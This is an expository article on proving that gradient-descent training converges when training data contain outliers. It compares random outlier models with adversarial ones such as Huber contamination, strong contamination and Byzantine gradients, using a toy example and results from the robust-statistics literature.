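# Proving that training converges despite outliers: random versus adversarial outlier models

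## How is convergence proved, and where do outliers enter the proof?

Training a machine-learning model means adjusting its numerical parameters to make its errors on a set of examples small. Most large datasets contain some wrong examples, because an annotator chose the wrong label, a sensor failed, or somebody tampered with the file. An outlier is a training example, or the gradient computed from it, that does not come from the process the model should learn; all others are inliers. The outlier fraction ε is the share of examples that are outliers.

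A convergence proof shows that a training procedure, run for long enough, brings the parameters to a specified point or region. When the data contain outliers, the proof also needs an assumption, called the outlier model, about how many there are and what values they can take. Some researchers assume that outliers are drawn at random from a distribution with helpful properties, such as a mean of zero. Others limit only the number of outliers and let an adversary choose their values. The two assumptions lead to very different theorems, sometimes about the same algorithm. Both concern corrupted training data, not inputs that an attacker perturbs after training to fool a finished model.

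### Gradients, step sizes and curvature

Let w be the model's parameters and fᵢ(w) the loss on example i, which grows with the model's error on that example. The training loss is the average over all n examples, (1/n) Σ fᵢ(w). Weissmann (2026) also calls this the empirical risk in *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods*. When the model predicts a number, fᵢ is usually the squared loss, half the squared difference between the prediction and the label.

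A toy problem illustrates most of what follows. The model is a single number w, the data are 100 numbers yᵢ, and the loss on each is ½(w − yᵢ)². Ninety of the data points are inliers equal to 0, so the right answer is w = 0. The other ten are outliers.

Gradient descent lowers a loss F by repeated small steps against its gradient ∇F, the vector of slopes in each parameter:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η∇F(wₜ).

The step size η, which machine-learning people usually call the learning rate, sets how far each step goes. Computing the gradient of the training loss takes a pass over every example, which is expensive. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) instead picks one example i at random and steps along its gradient alone:

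wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η∇fᵢ(wₜ).

If every example is equally likely to be picked, these single-example gradients average to the full gradient, so SGD moves in the right direction on average. Any one step may still raise the loss, which is why the textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) calls "descent" a bit of a misnomer.

How fast either method converges, and whether it does, depends on the shape of the loss. Garrigos and Gower (2023), in *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods*, collect the standard conditions. Smoothness limits how quickly the gradient can change, which keeps a short step from overshooting. A loss is L-smooth if, for all w and u,

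‖∇F(w) − ∇F(u)‖ ≤ L‖w − u‖,

where the bars denote length. Strong convexity sets a minimum on the curvature. A loss is μ-strongly convex, for some μ > 0, if

F(u) ≥ F(w) + ⟨∇F(w), u − w⟩ + (μ/2)‖u − w‖².

Such a loss is shaped like a bowl and has exactly one minimiser. The Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) condition is weaker. With F⋆ for the lowest value of the loss, it reads

F(w) − F⋆ ≤ ‖∇F(w)‖² / (2μ).

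Under the PL condition, the slope stays steep wherever the loss is well above its minimum, so training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. Every smooth, strongly convex function meets the condition, but so does w² + 3 sin²(w), which is not convex. Garrigos and Gower note that the squared loss of a neural network with more parameters than data points can also meet it, given a condition on the network's derivatives, though they warn that this is a strong assumption to make everywhere.

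In the toy problem the gradient on example i is w − yᵢ, and both L and μ equal 1.

### One step with a wrong gradient

Now let F be the clean loss, the average over the inliers alone. Its minimiser w⋆ is the clean optimum, and it is where training ought to end up. Nobody can compute ∇F, because nobody knows which examples are the inliers. The algorithm uses some other vector g, and Ajalloeian and Stich (2020), in *On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients*, split such a vector into three parts:

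g = ∇F(w) + bias + noise.

Unlike the bias, the noise averages to zero. Suppose the bias has length at most b and the noise has an average squared length of at most v. Outliers enter the proof through b, the gradient bias, and v, the gradient variance.

Take one step from wₜ and ask how far wₜ₊₁ lies from w⋆. Call the distance Dₜ. Averaging over the noise removes every term in which it appears once, because its mean is zero, and leaves only its square:

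E[Dₜ₊₁²] ≤ ‖wₜ − η∇F(wₜ) − w⋆ − η·bias‖² + η²v.

Suppose the loss is twice differentiable, strongly convex and smooth, and η is at most 1/L. Garrigos and Gower show that a step with the exact gradient then multiplies the distance Dₜ by at most 1 − ημ. The bias adds at most ηb, so the squared length on the right is at most ((1 − ημ)Dₜ + ηb)².

A small trick finishes the job. Write ηb as ημ times b/μ. The expression in the bracket is then a weighted average of Dₜ and b/μ, with weights 1 − ημ and ημ, and the square of an average never exceeds the average of the squares. Hence

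E[Dₜ₊₁²] ≤ (1 − ημ)Dₜ² + ηb²/μ + η²v.

Applying this over and over, and summing the geometric series, gives

E[Dₜ²] ≤ (1 − ημ)ᵗD₀² + b²/μ² + ηv/μ.

The effect of the starting point shrinks exponentially fast, leaving a bias term and a variance term. Only the variance term contains the step size η, because in the one-step inequality the correction and the error from bias are both proportional to η, while the error from noise is proportional to η². Halving the step size halves both the correction and the bias error, so their balance stays the same, but it quarters the noise error. However small the steps and however long the run, the bound never falls below a distance of b/μ, which is called the error floor.

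With b = 0, the formula has the same form as the textbook result for SGD. Garrigos and Gower's version has a factor of two in the last term because they measure the variance only at the optimum, so their bound must allow for not knowing it elsewhere.

Ajalloeian and Stich prove the same kind of bound for the excess loss F(w) − F⋆ under the PL condition, without requiring strong convexity. In the simplest case its floor is b²/(2μ), plus a variance term that shrinks with η. *A Guide Through the Zoo of Biased SGD* (2023) also concludes, from weaker assumptions on the gradients, that the guaranteed neighbourhood has a minimum size that no step size removes. Ajalloeian and Stich also construct biased gradients for which training stops exactly at the floor given by their bound for smooth losses, so the floor is not an artefact of loose algebra.

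Ajalloeian and Stich also show that a bias that shrinks in proportion to the true gradient, and stays smaller than it, leaves no error floor and only slows training. Bias does harm when it persists at the clean optimum. Some curvature is necessary, because on a flat enough loss a bounded gradient error can push the parameters arbitrarily far. Their example is a convex loss whose slope stays between −1 and 1, with a constant bias of −2 added to the gradient. The biased slope is negative everywhere, so w grows without bound at any step size.

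### Ten outliers, placed two ways

If all ten outliers are at +10, the mean of the 100 numbers is 1, so the average gradient is w − 1, whereas the clean gradient is w. The bias therefore has length 1 at every w. Gradient descent converges to w = 1, which is exactly the floor b/μ, and SGD ends up fluctuating around the same point.

Put five at +10 and five at −10 instead. The outlier fraction is still a tenth and each outlier is as far out as before, but the mean is now 0 and the bias is gone. Full gradient descent goes straight to the right answer. SGD does not, because one step in ten still uses a point at +10 or −10. Each update is

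wₜ₊₁ = (1 − η)wₜ + ηy,

with y the number just drawn, whose variance is 10. Once the run has settled, its variance V must reproduce itself from one step to the next, so V = (1 − η)²V + 10η², which gives

V = 10η/(2 − η).

*Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training image generators, derives the general formula for a one-dimensional quadratic loss. This is the case with curvature 1 and noise variance 10. With all ten outliers on one side, the same calculation gives a variance of 9η/(2 − η) around the wrong centre. The long-run average squared distance from the clean optimum is then as follows.

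| Step size η | Five outliers at +10, five at −10 | All ten outliers at +10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 1.47 |
| 0.01 | 0.050 | 1.05 |
| 0.001 | 0.0050 | 1.005 |

The two datasets are equally harmful at the largest step size, because w jumps to whichever number came up last. As the step size shrinks, one column approaches 0 and the other approaches 1.

Other ways of reducing the noise in SGD also help with balanced outliers but not with one-sided ones, which shift the minimiser itself. Averaging the gradients of several examples at each step divides v by the number of examples (if the draws are independent) but does not change b. With a decaying step size of 1/t at step t, w is exactly the running average of the numbers drawn so far. For the balanced data it has variance 10/t around 0, and for the one-sided data it converges to 1. A third option is to keep the step size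 constant and average the successive values of w. *Bridging the Gap between Constant Step Size Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) shows that for a quadratic loss these values oscillate around the true minimiser, so their average converges to it. For other losses the centre of the oscillation is off by an amount of the order of the step size.

Talak, Georgiou and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Robust Training of Machine Learning Models*, plot the balanced case for a linear regression with zero-mean outliers. Full gradient descent moves smoothly to the solution, while SGD with one example per step moves erratically. They use the plot to criticise a common test of whether a loss is robust, which checks only whether outliers move the minimiser when data are unlimited. Squared loss passes this test for zero-mean outliers of any severity, even though a single outlier can ruin the fit when data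 are finite.

In the toy problem, the outliers in a finite sample usually don't cancel exactly, because "zero-mean" describes their distribution rather than the ten points drawn. If each outlier is +10 or −10 with equal probability, the mean of the 100 numbers typically differs from 0 by about 0.32. With 10,000 numbers, a thousand of them outliers, it differs by about 0.03. The error goes to zero as the sample grows, a property that statisticians call consistency. An adversary who controls a tenth of the data can put all the outliers at +10, which makes the error 1 at every sample size, or at +1,000, which makes it 100.

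The outlier model affects the proof through the bias b. If the model makes outliers cancel, the bias disappears and only variance remains, which small steps and enough iterations can control. If the model limits only the number of outliers, b has no bound under plain SGD, so a proof must first change the algorithm to keep its gradient close to the clean one whatever the outliers are. University of Washington's *Lecture 17* (2025) takes this approach and shows that if every gradient is within α of the true one, gradient descent on a smooth, strongly convex loss ends within a constant multiple of α of the optimum.

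### Three results that go by the name of convergence

Papers on training with outliers use "convergence" for at least three different results, and a reader who misses which one a paper proves can conclude far more than the proof supports.

The weakest kind of convergence, for this purpose, is reaching a stationary point of the corrupted loss, where the gradient of the average over all the data, outliers included, is zero. Weissmann proves that for any smooth loss, if gradient descent has a constant step size below 2/L, every point on which its path accumulates is stationary. The theorem requires neither convexity nor any assumption about outliers, because they are part of the loss. On the one-sided toy data, the corrupted loss has one stationary point, w = 1, and training converges to it. An engineer who watches the training loss level off is seeing only this kind of convergence.

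In *Quantile-based Loss Filtering for Outlier-Robust Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Haddock, Ma and Rebrova (2026) explicitly aim for the strongest result, reaching the clean optimum, and assume no probability model for the outliers. At each step, their algorithm draws k examples, keeps the fraction q with the lowest losses, and updates on one of those at random. Their main theorem gives conditions under which the expected squared distance to the clean optimum shrinks geometrically to zero. With all ten outliers at +10, drawing 80 of the 100 numbers and keeping the 40 with the lowest losses meets these conditions for any step size below 0.48, so w goes to 0, whereas SGD would go to 1.

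This result assumes that every inlier has zero loss at the clean optimum. Ninety points at exactly 0 satisfy the assumption. If they were scattered around 0 instead, they would violate it, and Haddock and colleagues expect training to stop some distance from the optimum in that case.

Most results about outliers of unrestricted value give the third kind of guarantee, convergence to a neighbourhood of the clean optimum. The main content of such a theorem is the size of that neighbourhood, and for many problems there are provable limits on how small any algorithm can make it. Authors measure the size by the distance to the clean optimum, the excess clean loss or the length of the clean gradient, which at w = 1 in the toy problem are 1, ½ and 1 respectively. Under strong convexity, a small clean gradient implies a small distance to the clean optimum. Without it, a small clean gradient may mean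 only that training has stopped on a plateau.

Talak and colleagues state a theorem that plain SGD, given small enough steps, comes as close as desired to the lowest clean loss if the outliers' average squared effect on the gradient stays below some bound throughout the run. The one-sided toy data meet this condition, yet SGD still ends up near 1. Bounding the size of the outliers' effects is therefore not enough. The effects must also cancel on average, which Talak and colleagues assume in their lemma on gradient variance but do not list among this theorem's conditions.

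## What does each outlier model allow?

The mildest outliers that researchers assume are random errors that cancel on average. The most severe come from an attacker who answers every step of training with whatever vector does the most damage. The table lists nine outlier models, roughly from weakest to strongest. *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response* (Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues, 2026) calls one model weaker than a second if the second permits every data distribution that the first permits, so any guarantee that holds under the stronger model also holds under the weaker one. A weaker model is a more demanding assumption about the data because it allows the corrupter to do less.

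The examples use an imaginary dataset of house sales. The input x describes a house, and the label y is its price, except in the second row, where y is whether the house sold within a month. In the formulas, f(x) is the correct label, ξ is an error, P is the clean distribution and E is an average.

| Outlier model | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-mean additive noise | y = f(x) + ξ, with E[ξ] = 0 for every x | Valuers guess the prices, and for every type of house their guesses average out to the true price |
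| Symmetric label flips | y is wrong with probability η < ½, whatever x is | A clerk ticks the wrong box on a random tenth of the forms |
| Heavy-tailed noise | y = f(x) + ξ, with E[ξ] = 0 for every x and E[∣ξ∣¹⁺ᵟ] finite for some δ ≤ 1 | A few houses sell for many times the expected price |
| Input-independent noise | y = f(x) + ξ, with ξ independent of x and ∣ξ∣ ≤ 1 for a share α of the examples | A software fault adds a million to a random 30% of the prices |
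| Massart noise | y = f(x) + bν, where b is 1 with probability p < ½ and otherwise 0, and ν is anything | A dishonest agent gets a random tenth of the records and resets each price after looking at the house |
| Huber contamination | (x, y) comes from (1 − ε)P + εQ, for any Q | A tenth of the records come from a website that invents both houses and prices |
| Contamination within total variation distance ε | (x, y) comes from any P′ with TV(P, P′) ≤ ε | The website also drops cheap sales to make room for its inventions |
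| Strong contamination | n draws from P, of which an adversary replaces up to εn | An insider reads the finished file and rewrites the tenth that will do the most harm |
| Byzantine gradients | at every step, up to εm of m machines send any vector | Estate agencies train a model jointly, and hackers control some of their machines |

The rows don't form a strict hierarchy. Random label flips, for instance, are not zero-mean noise. If the labels are +1 and −1 and f(x) is the correct one, flipping a tenth of them at random makes the average label 0.8f(x), which is biased towards the wrong answer but keeps the correct sign. Angluin and Laird proposed this model in 1988. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) treats it as the standard example of benign noise, which affects all examples in the same way.

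The extreme values in heavy-tailed noise come from P itself, so they are not outliers in the strict sense. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (Kamath, 2024) therefore treats heavy-tailed noise as a separate problem from contamination, but its effect on training is similar. *Consistent regression when oblivious outliers overwhelm* (d'Orsi, Novikov and Steurer, 2020) gives the condition in the table as one way to model such noise. If δ is below 1, this condition allows the errors to have infinite variance. The gradient variance v can then be infinite too, which would make the term ηv/μ in the error bound for SGD useless at any step size.

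For their own results, d'Orsi and colleagues assume input-independent noise. They fix the errors before drawing the inputs, require a share α of them to be at most 1 in size, and put no limit on the rest. Diakonikolas and colleagues distinguish two versions of this noise. In one, the corruption adds an error to the correct label, as the software fault does. In the other, it replaces the label with a value chosen without regard to the house, such as 999,999. Reversing the sign of each corrupted label requires knowing the correct label, so neither version allows it. Massart noise does, as Jeong, Needell and Rebrova point out in *Stochastic gradient descent for streaming linear and rectified linear systems* (2024). A coin toss still determines which examples the corrupter may change, but the corrupter can use both the input and the correct label to change them.

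### Four choices behind two labels

Neighbouring models in the table differ in four separate ways: how far they restrict the outliers' distribution, what the corrupter may alter, what it knows, and whether it acts once or at every step. They therefore do not form a single scale from distributional to adversarial.

The restriction on the law separates input-independent noise from Massart noise. Suppose a model predicts wx from a single number x, with squared loss. The gradient on one example is (wx − y)x, so an error e in the label changes it by −ex. If e is independent of x and has a finite mean, and the inputs average to zero, these changes also average to zero. The software fault therefore creates no gradient bias here, even though all its errors are positive. An agent who looks at x first can set e = 1,000x. Every change is then −1,000x², which is never positive, so the changes cannot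 cancel.

Massart noise and Huber contamination both corrupt examples chosen at random, but Massart noise changes only the labels, while Huber contamination can change the inputs too. Diakonikolas and colleagues study label-only corruption of the Massart type and show that it is a special case of Huber's model in which the outliers' inputs have the same distribution as the clean ones. In a linear model, each example's gradient lies along its input x, so a wrong label can only change the gradient's length or reverse its direction. A corrupter who also chooses the input can point the gradient in any direction.

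The total variation model also lets a corrupter remove clean examples, which Huber's model does not. If cottages make up 5% of clean sales, they still make up at least 4.5% of the data after Huber contamination with ε = 0.1. The total variation distance between two distributions is the smallest probability that a draw from one differs from a draw from the other, over all ways of pairing the draws. With a budget of 0.1, a corrupter can therefore turn every cottage into something else. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, call the total variation model strictly stronger. Prasad, Suggala and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Estimation via Robust Gradient Estimation*, describe the two models as equivalent, but the cottages are a counterexample.

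Diakonikolas and colleagues also describe a model in which only labels can be wrong, and the rate of wrong labels may vary from house to house as long as it averages ε. This model is neither weaker nor stronger than Huber's. It allows a corrupter to falsify the price of every cottage, which Huber contamination with ε = 0.1 does not. Unlike Huber contamination, it does not allow the corrupter to invent a house.

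A model can also place the corruption in the gradient. Talak and colleagues write the gradient on an outlier as the clean gradient plus an unknown vector hᵢ(w), and they verify that outliers in regression and classification fit this form. When the outlier is a training example, the loss function limits what hᵢ can be, but a hacked machine that sends gradients directly can send any vector. Under the loss |w − y|, for instance, a training example with y at a million has a gradient of magnitude 1, the same as any other example.

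Total variation contamination and strong contamination permit the same changes at the same rate, and differ in what the adversary knows. Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, make this precise by putting a price ρ(z, z′) on turning an example z into z′. A sample-adaptive adversary, which sees the drawn sample, may make any set of changes for which

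(1/n) Σ ρ(zᵢ, zᵢ′) ≤ 1.

A sample-oblivious adversary must choose its changes before the sample is drawn, so it changes the distribution instead of the sample. Each change to a data point has a weight, and the expected weight must be at most 1. If every change has weight 1/ε, an adversary that sees the sample produces strong contamination, and a sample-oblivious adversary produces contamination within total variation distance ε. Giving changes to inputs infinite weight restricts either adversary to changing labels.

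Learning theorists also use adversaries with partial knowledge. Under malicious noise, as Blanc and colleagues define it, the examples arrive one at a time, and with probability η the adversary may replace the latest one, knowing the earlier examples but not the later ones. Under nasty noise, the adversary sees the whole sample first and also chooses which examples to replace. Choosing the examples is a separate power from seeing them all, and Blanc and colleagues define a version of malicious noise in which the adversary sees the whole sample but may replace only randomly selected examples.

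Unlike Huber contamination, strong contamination therefore lets the adversary see the sample and remove points from it, as Kamath notes. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) defines a model in between, whose adversary sees the clean examples but can only add to them. *Robust Signal Detection with Quadratically Convex Orthosymmetric Constraints* (2023) points out another difference, which is that strong contamination caps the number of outliers, whereas Huber's model fixes it only on average. With 100 examples and ε = 0.1, Huber's model produces more than ten outliers about 42% of the time. With 10,000 examples the difference hardly matters, because the share of outliers typically strays from 10% by only 0.3 percentage points.

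The last choice is whether the adversary corrupts the data once, before training, or controls machines during training and can respond to the current parameters. Suppose that 100 machines each hold one number from the toy problem, and that a server averages the gradients they send. The 90 honest machines hold zeros and send w. If the ten hacked machines send −9w, the average is zero and training stays wherever it started. Ten outliers in a fixed file can't do this, because the average gradient is then w minus the mean of the data, which is zero only when w equals that mean. Hacked machines can also change how they respond from one step to the next. There may then be no fixed corrupted loss, so theorems about reaching its stationary points don't apply.

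Jeong and colleagues' adversary also acts repeatedly, but with less power. Examples arrive one at a time, and for each one the adversary has probability p of being allowed to change the label.

### Random draws with worst-case guarantees

Huber contamination is easy to misclassify because its outliers are random draws from a distribution Q, which sounds like a distributional model. Talak and colleagues classify it that way, saying that the outlier term follows a distribution in Huber's model but is arbitrary in their own analysis. They cite Prasad and colleagues as an example of work that uses Huber's model, but Prasad and colleagues describe it as a model of "arbitrary outliers".

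Talak and colleagues draw a real but narrow distinction. The outliers in Huber's model are independent of the inliers, so they can't be tailored to the particular sample. But they can take any value, because a theorem about Huber contamination must hold for every Q, including the most harmful one. In the toy problem, a Q with all its weight on +1,000 does about as much damage as an adversary who puts ten outliers there. The guarantees are therefore worst-case, and the model belongs with the adversarial ones. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) calls the model "quite pessimistic" because it rules out consistency whenever ε stays constant as the data grow.

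### Two meanings of "oblivious"

In papers on regression, "oblivious" noise doesn't depend on the inputs, while "adaptive" noise may. In papers on statistical adversaries, an oblivious adversary hasn't seen the drawn sample, while an adaptive one has.

One corrupter can be adaptive in the first sense and oblivious in the second. Suppose the dishonest agent will receive a random tenth of the records and decides, before any sale takes place, to halve the price if the house has a garden and double it otherwise. Diakonikolas and colleagues would call these errors adaptive because they depend on the input, but Blanc and Valiant would call the adversary oblivious because the agent chose the rule before seeing any data. "Input-independent" and "sample-oblivious" are clearer names for the two properties.

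Confusing the two senses of "oblivious" can lead to wrong conclusions. d'Orsi and colleagues prove consistency when "oblivious" outliers make up nearly all of the data. A reader who takes the word in its other sense might expect the same result under Huber contamination, where even a constant 1% of outliers makes consistency impossible.

### Where the models came from

Robust statistics goes back to John Tukey's work in 1960 and Peter Huber's in 1964, which introduced the mixture model (1 − ε)P + εQ. According to *Information-Computation Tradeoffs for Noiseless Linear Regression with Oblivious Contamination* (2025), statisticians strengthened this model to contamination in total variation distance in 1965, and the strong contamination model followed in 2016.

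Meanwhile, computer scientists developed models for learning from labelled examples. In 1984 Leslie Valiant proposed probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, in which the examples are random but their labels are always right. A year later he added malicious noise, under which labels can be wrong. Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz introduced nasty noise in 2002. Diakonikolas and Kane describe strong contamination as the counterpart of nasty noise for data without labels.

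For decades the main obstacle was computation. Tukey extended the median to many dimensions in 1975, and the result is highly robust, but computing it is NP-hard, so no efficient method is likely to exist. Faster substitutes, such as taking the median of each coordinate separately, can have an error that grows with the square root of the dimension, which is a factor of 1,000 for a gradient with a million entries. Kamath quotes Huber complaining in 1997 that the recently proposed methods seemed impractical even for a regression with a 2,000 by 50 matrix.

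In 2016, two groups found efficient algorithms for estimating a mean under contamination. The error of Lai, Rao and Vempala's algorithm grows only very slowly with the dimension. In the algorithm of Diakonikolas, Kamath, Kane, Li, Moitra and Stewart, the error from contamination depends only on the outlier fraction. Prasad and colleagues then applied such estimators to training. The gradient of the average loss is itself a mean, so a robust estimate of it can replace the plain average at each step of gradient descent.

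### The breakdown point

Classical robust statistics also supplied a score for methods called the breakdown point, which is the largest share of outliers a method can tolerate before its error can become arbitrarily large. For the mean it is zero, because one outlier far enough away can move the mean anywhere. For the median it is one half. If 49 of the toy problem's 100 numbers are outliers, the median is still 0 wherever they lie, but 50 outliers at +1,000 move it to 500. The trimmed mean's breakdown point is between these two. If the trimmed mean discards the ten lowest and ten highest numbers, ten outliers leave the result at 0. With eleven outliers at +1,000, one remains among the 80 numbers that are averaged and moves the result to 12.5.

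The breakdown point is the fraction of outliers at which the error stops being bounded, so a high breakdown point does not imply a small error. If the inliers follow a bell curve instead of all being 0, outliers that make up a tenth of the data and lie far to one side move the median by about 0.14 standard deviations, however large the sample.

The limit of one half also depends on the outlier model. Once arbitrary outliers make up half the data, they can look like a second clean dataset, and nobody can tell which half is genuine. Random outliers drawn from a restricted distribution can't do this. The algorithm that Jeong and colleagues analyse tolerates any corruption rate below one half under Massart noise, and any rate below 1 if the corruption is input-independent and symmetric. For many training methods, nobody knows the threshold. Talak and colleagues considered a similar notion for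 their algorithm, but found it hard to relate convergence explicitly to the outlier fraction.

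## What can be proved when outliers follow a distribution?

Restricting the outliers' distribution can help a proof in two ways. The outliers' effects on the gradient may cancel on average, as they do for the balanced outliers in the toy problem, or the outliers may differ statistically from the signal, so that an algorithm with enough data can separate the two. The resulting guarantees can be far stronger than any that hold against an adversary, and some hold even when most labels are wrong. But an adversary who picks the outliers after seeing the inputs can break the assumptions these guarantees depend on.

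### Random label flips

Suppose a classifier sorts pictures into K classes. For each picture, it outputs probabilities u₁, …, u_K that add up to 1. If the label is class j, the cross-entropy loss, the usual choice for neural networks, is log(1/uⱼ), and the mean absolute error is 2 − 2uⱼ. Now suppose a random share ε of the labels is replaced with wrong ones, each wrong class being equally likely.

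Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, give a condition under which these flips do not move the minimiser. Write Lᵢ for the loss that a prediction would incur if the label were i. A loss is symmetric if L₁ + … + L_K equals the same constant C for every prediction. For the mean absolute error the sum is always 2K − 2. On a picture whose correct label is j, the average loss under the clerk's flips is

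(1 − ε)Lⱼ + (ε/(K − 1)) × (sum of Lᵢ over the wrong labels).

With a symmetric loss, the sum over the wrong labels is C − Lⱼ, so the average becomes

εC/(K − 1) + (1 − εK/(K − 1)) Lⱼ.

The flips multiply the clean loss by a factor and add a constant. The factor is positive as long as ε is below 1 − 1/K, so the same parameters give the lowest loss with or without the flips. With ten classes and 60% of labels wrong, the noisy loss is 1.2 + Lⱼ/3. At 90% the factor reaches zero, because every class is then equally likely to be the label and the labels contain no information.

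Cross-entropy is not symmetric. Its average under the flips is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the frequencies of the labels, which in the 60% example are 0.4 for the correct class and about 0.067 for each of the others. On clean data, the best prediction is 1 for the correct class. The correct class still has the highest probability under the flips, so a model flexible enough to fit every picture separately would classify them all correctly. A less flexible model must accept larger errors on some pictures to reduce errors on others, and the flips change how the loss weighs those errors against each other.

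Symmetry is sufficient for noise tolerance but not necessary. *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (Hu and Ma, 2026) describes a wider family, the asymmetric losses, which also tolerate noise when clean labels dominate.

The theorem is about where the minimum lies and does not show that SGD reaches it. Raising the model's score for the labelled class lowers cross-entropy at a rate of 1 − uⱼ, but lowers mean absolute error at only 2uⱼ(1 − uⱼ). If uⱼ, the probability of the labelled class, is 0.01, the second rate is a fiftieth of the first. This limits the damage from wrong labels that the model already gives a low probability, but early in training it also slows learning from correct ones. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that training with this loss is slow, and Hu and Ma find that neural networks trained with other robust losses can still overfit wrong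 labels late in training.

The proof also assumes that labels are flipped at random, regardless of what the image shows. Suppose that in a balanced ten-class dataset, 60% of cats are labeled "dog" and every other label is correct. Only 6% of all labels are wrong, but the mean absolute error is lowest when the model classifies cats as dogs. For flips that depend on the class, Ghosh and colleagues prove noise tolerance only if each wrong label is less common than the correct one within every class, and if the loss on clean data can reach zero.

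### From squared to absolute loss

Squared loss has a similar property for zero-mean outliers. If a label is f + ξ, where f is correct and the error ξ has mean zero, the expected loss of predicting w is

½(w − f)² + ½E[ξ²].

The outliers again only add a constant to the expected loss, provided that E[ξ²] is finite. As in the toy problem, though, they rarely cancel exactly in a finite sample, and a single one can ruin the fit. For some distributions, more data don't help at all. The Cauchy distribution, for example, looks like a bell curve but has tails too heavy for a mean to exist. The average of a million draws from it is as widely spread as a single draw. A corrupter who sees the input can also give the errors a non-zero mean for some types of house, and then even the expected loss has the wrong minimiser.

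The absolute loss solves the finite-sample problem if the noise is input-independent. Let the label be

y = ⟨x, w⋆⟩ + e + ξ,

where e is ordinary measurement noise with standard deviation σ, and ξ is an error of any size that is zero on the inliers. The gradient of |y − ⟨x, w⟩| is −x if the label lies above the prediction and +x if it lies below. At w⋆ the gap between label and prediction is e + ξ, which is independent of x, so the average gradient is a product of two averages:

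−E[sign(e + ξ)] × E[x].

If the inputs average to zero, this is zero whatever the distribution of ξ. The software fault in the house-price data therefore leaves w⋆ in place, because houses with above-average and below-average x push in opposite directions. (A constant term, such as a base price, gets no such protection. Its input is always 1, so one-sided errors shift it.)

The squared loss has no gradient bias here either if ξ has a finite mean, but its gradient grows with ξ. The absolute loss gives every example a gradient of length ‖x‖, so outliers cannot increase the gradient variance.

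Training also needs the loss to have some curvature at w⋆. Outliers reduce this curvature but don't move the minimum. When w moves slightly away from w⋆, the sign of the error changes only for examples whose labels lie very close to the prediction. If the outliers' errors are large, these examples are nearly all inliers. For Gaussian noise, the curvature is then √(2/π)(1 − ε)/σ times the variance of the inputs.

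Pesme and Flammarion (2020), in *Online Robust Regression via SGD on the ℓ1 loss*, turn this argument into a convergence theorem. They run SGD on the absolute loss, using each example once, and average the successive parameters. If the inputs and the ordinary noise follow bell curves, the main term in the expected squared prediction error after n examples is of order

σ²d / ((1 − ε̃)²n),

where d is the number of parameters. The effective outlier fraction ε̃ is never larger than ε, because outliers whose errors are small compared with σ hardly count. Further terms depend on the starting point and the step size, and they also shrink at least as fast as 1/n, up to logarithms. The theorem holds for any outlier fraction below 1. Without the curvature near w⋆, the standard rate for a convex loss would be only 1/√n.

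With 90% of labels far off, the main term of the error bound is 100 times larger than for clean data, so the same accuracy takes 100 times as many examples. If the outliers could be identified and deleted, it would take only ten times as many. Pesme and Flammarion leave open whether an algorithm can match this in their setting.

If the errors depend on x, the average gradient no longer splits into a product. Suppose x is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a tenth of the labels receive a huge error with the same sign as x. Every outlier pushes w upwards, so the absolute loss is lowest about 0.14σ above w⋆, however large the sample.

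*Near-Optimal Streaming Heavy-Tailed Statistical Estimation with Clipped SGD* (2024) also gives a guarantee for the absolute loss, but it requires only that the noise have a median of zero for every input, rather than full independence. The size of an error may then depend on the house, as long as prices are as likely to be too high as too low for each type of house. The corrupter in the last example violates this assumption too.

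### Regression with mostly wrong labels

d'Orsi and colleagues prove consistency for the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. With α again the share of labels whose error is at most 1 in size, bell-curve inputs and n at least a constant times d/α², the squared distance between the estimate and w⋆ is at most of order

d/(α²n).

The bound can improve even if the share of good labels shrinks as the dataset grows. If the share falls from 10% of 10,000 labels to 1% of 100 million, α²n rises from 100 to 10,000, and the bound improves a hundredfold.

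The square on α is unavoidable in this model. If all the errors follow a single bell curve with standard deviation 1/α, roughly a fraction α of them are below 1 in absolute value. The best possible squared error for such noise is the variance times d/n, which is d/(α²n).

d'Orsi and colleagues also analyse a much simpler algorithm, which shows how independence separates outliers from signal. With one input and labels y = xw⋆ + ξ, divide each label by its input:

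y/x = w⋆ + ξ/x.

If x follows a bell curve centered at zero and is independent of ξ, then ξ/x is equally likely to be positive or negative, even if every error is +1,000,000. The median of the ratios therefore converges to w⋆. With many inputs, the algorithm does this for each coordinate in turn, subtracts the prediction from the labels and repeats on fresh examples. By contrast, an error of ξ = 1,000x moves the ratio to w⋆ + 1,000, and if most labels have such errors, the median is also w⋆ + 1,000. Fixing the errors before drawing the inputs prevents the errors from depending on the inputs in this way.

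The Huber loss can work when the inputs don't follow a bell curve, but each parameter must depend on more than a handful of examples. If only three houses in the data have a swimming pool, three bad labels can ruin the estimate of what a pool is worth, even when the errors are random. d'Orsi and colleagues express this requirement as a condition on the whole set of inputs and show that some version of it is necessary. For these general inputs, they assume the errors are independent and symmetric around zero.

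An earlier method, from *Adaptive Hard Thresholding for Near-optimal Consistent Robust Regression* (2019), instead tries to remove the outliers. Suggala, Bhatia and colleagues alternate between fitting a least-squares model and discarding the examples that fit it badly. With a fixed cut-off, this can get stuck at a poor solution when there are many outliers, so their algorithm adapts the cut-off and adds randomness to it. They prove consistency when as few as about 1/log log n of the n labels are uncorrupted. That share tends to zero extremely slowly. At a million examples it is still about 38%, ignoring an unspecified constant, so the theorem is much weaker in practice than "almost all labels corrupted" suggests.

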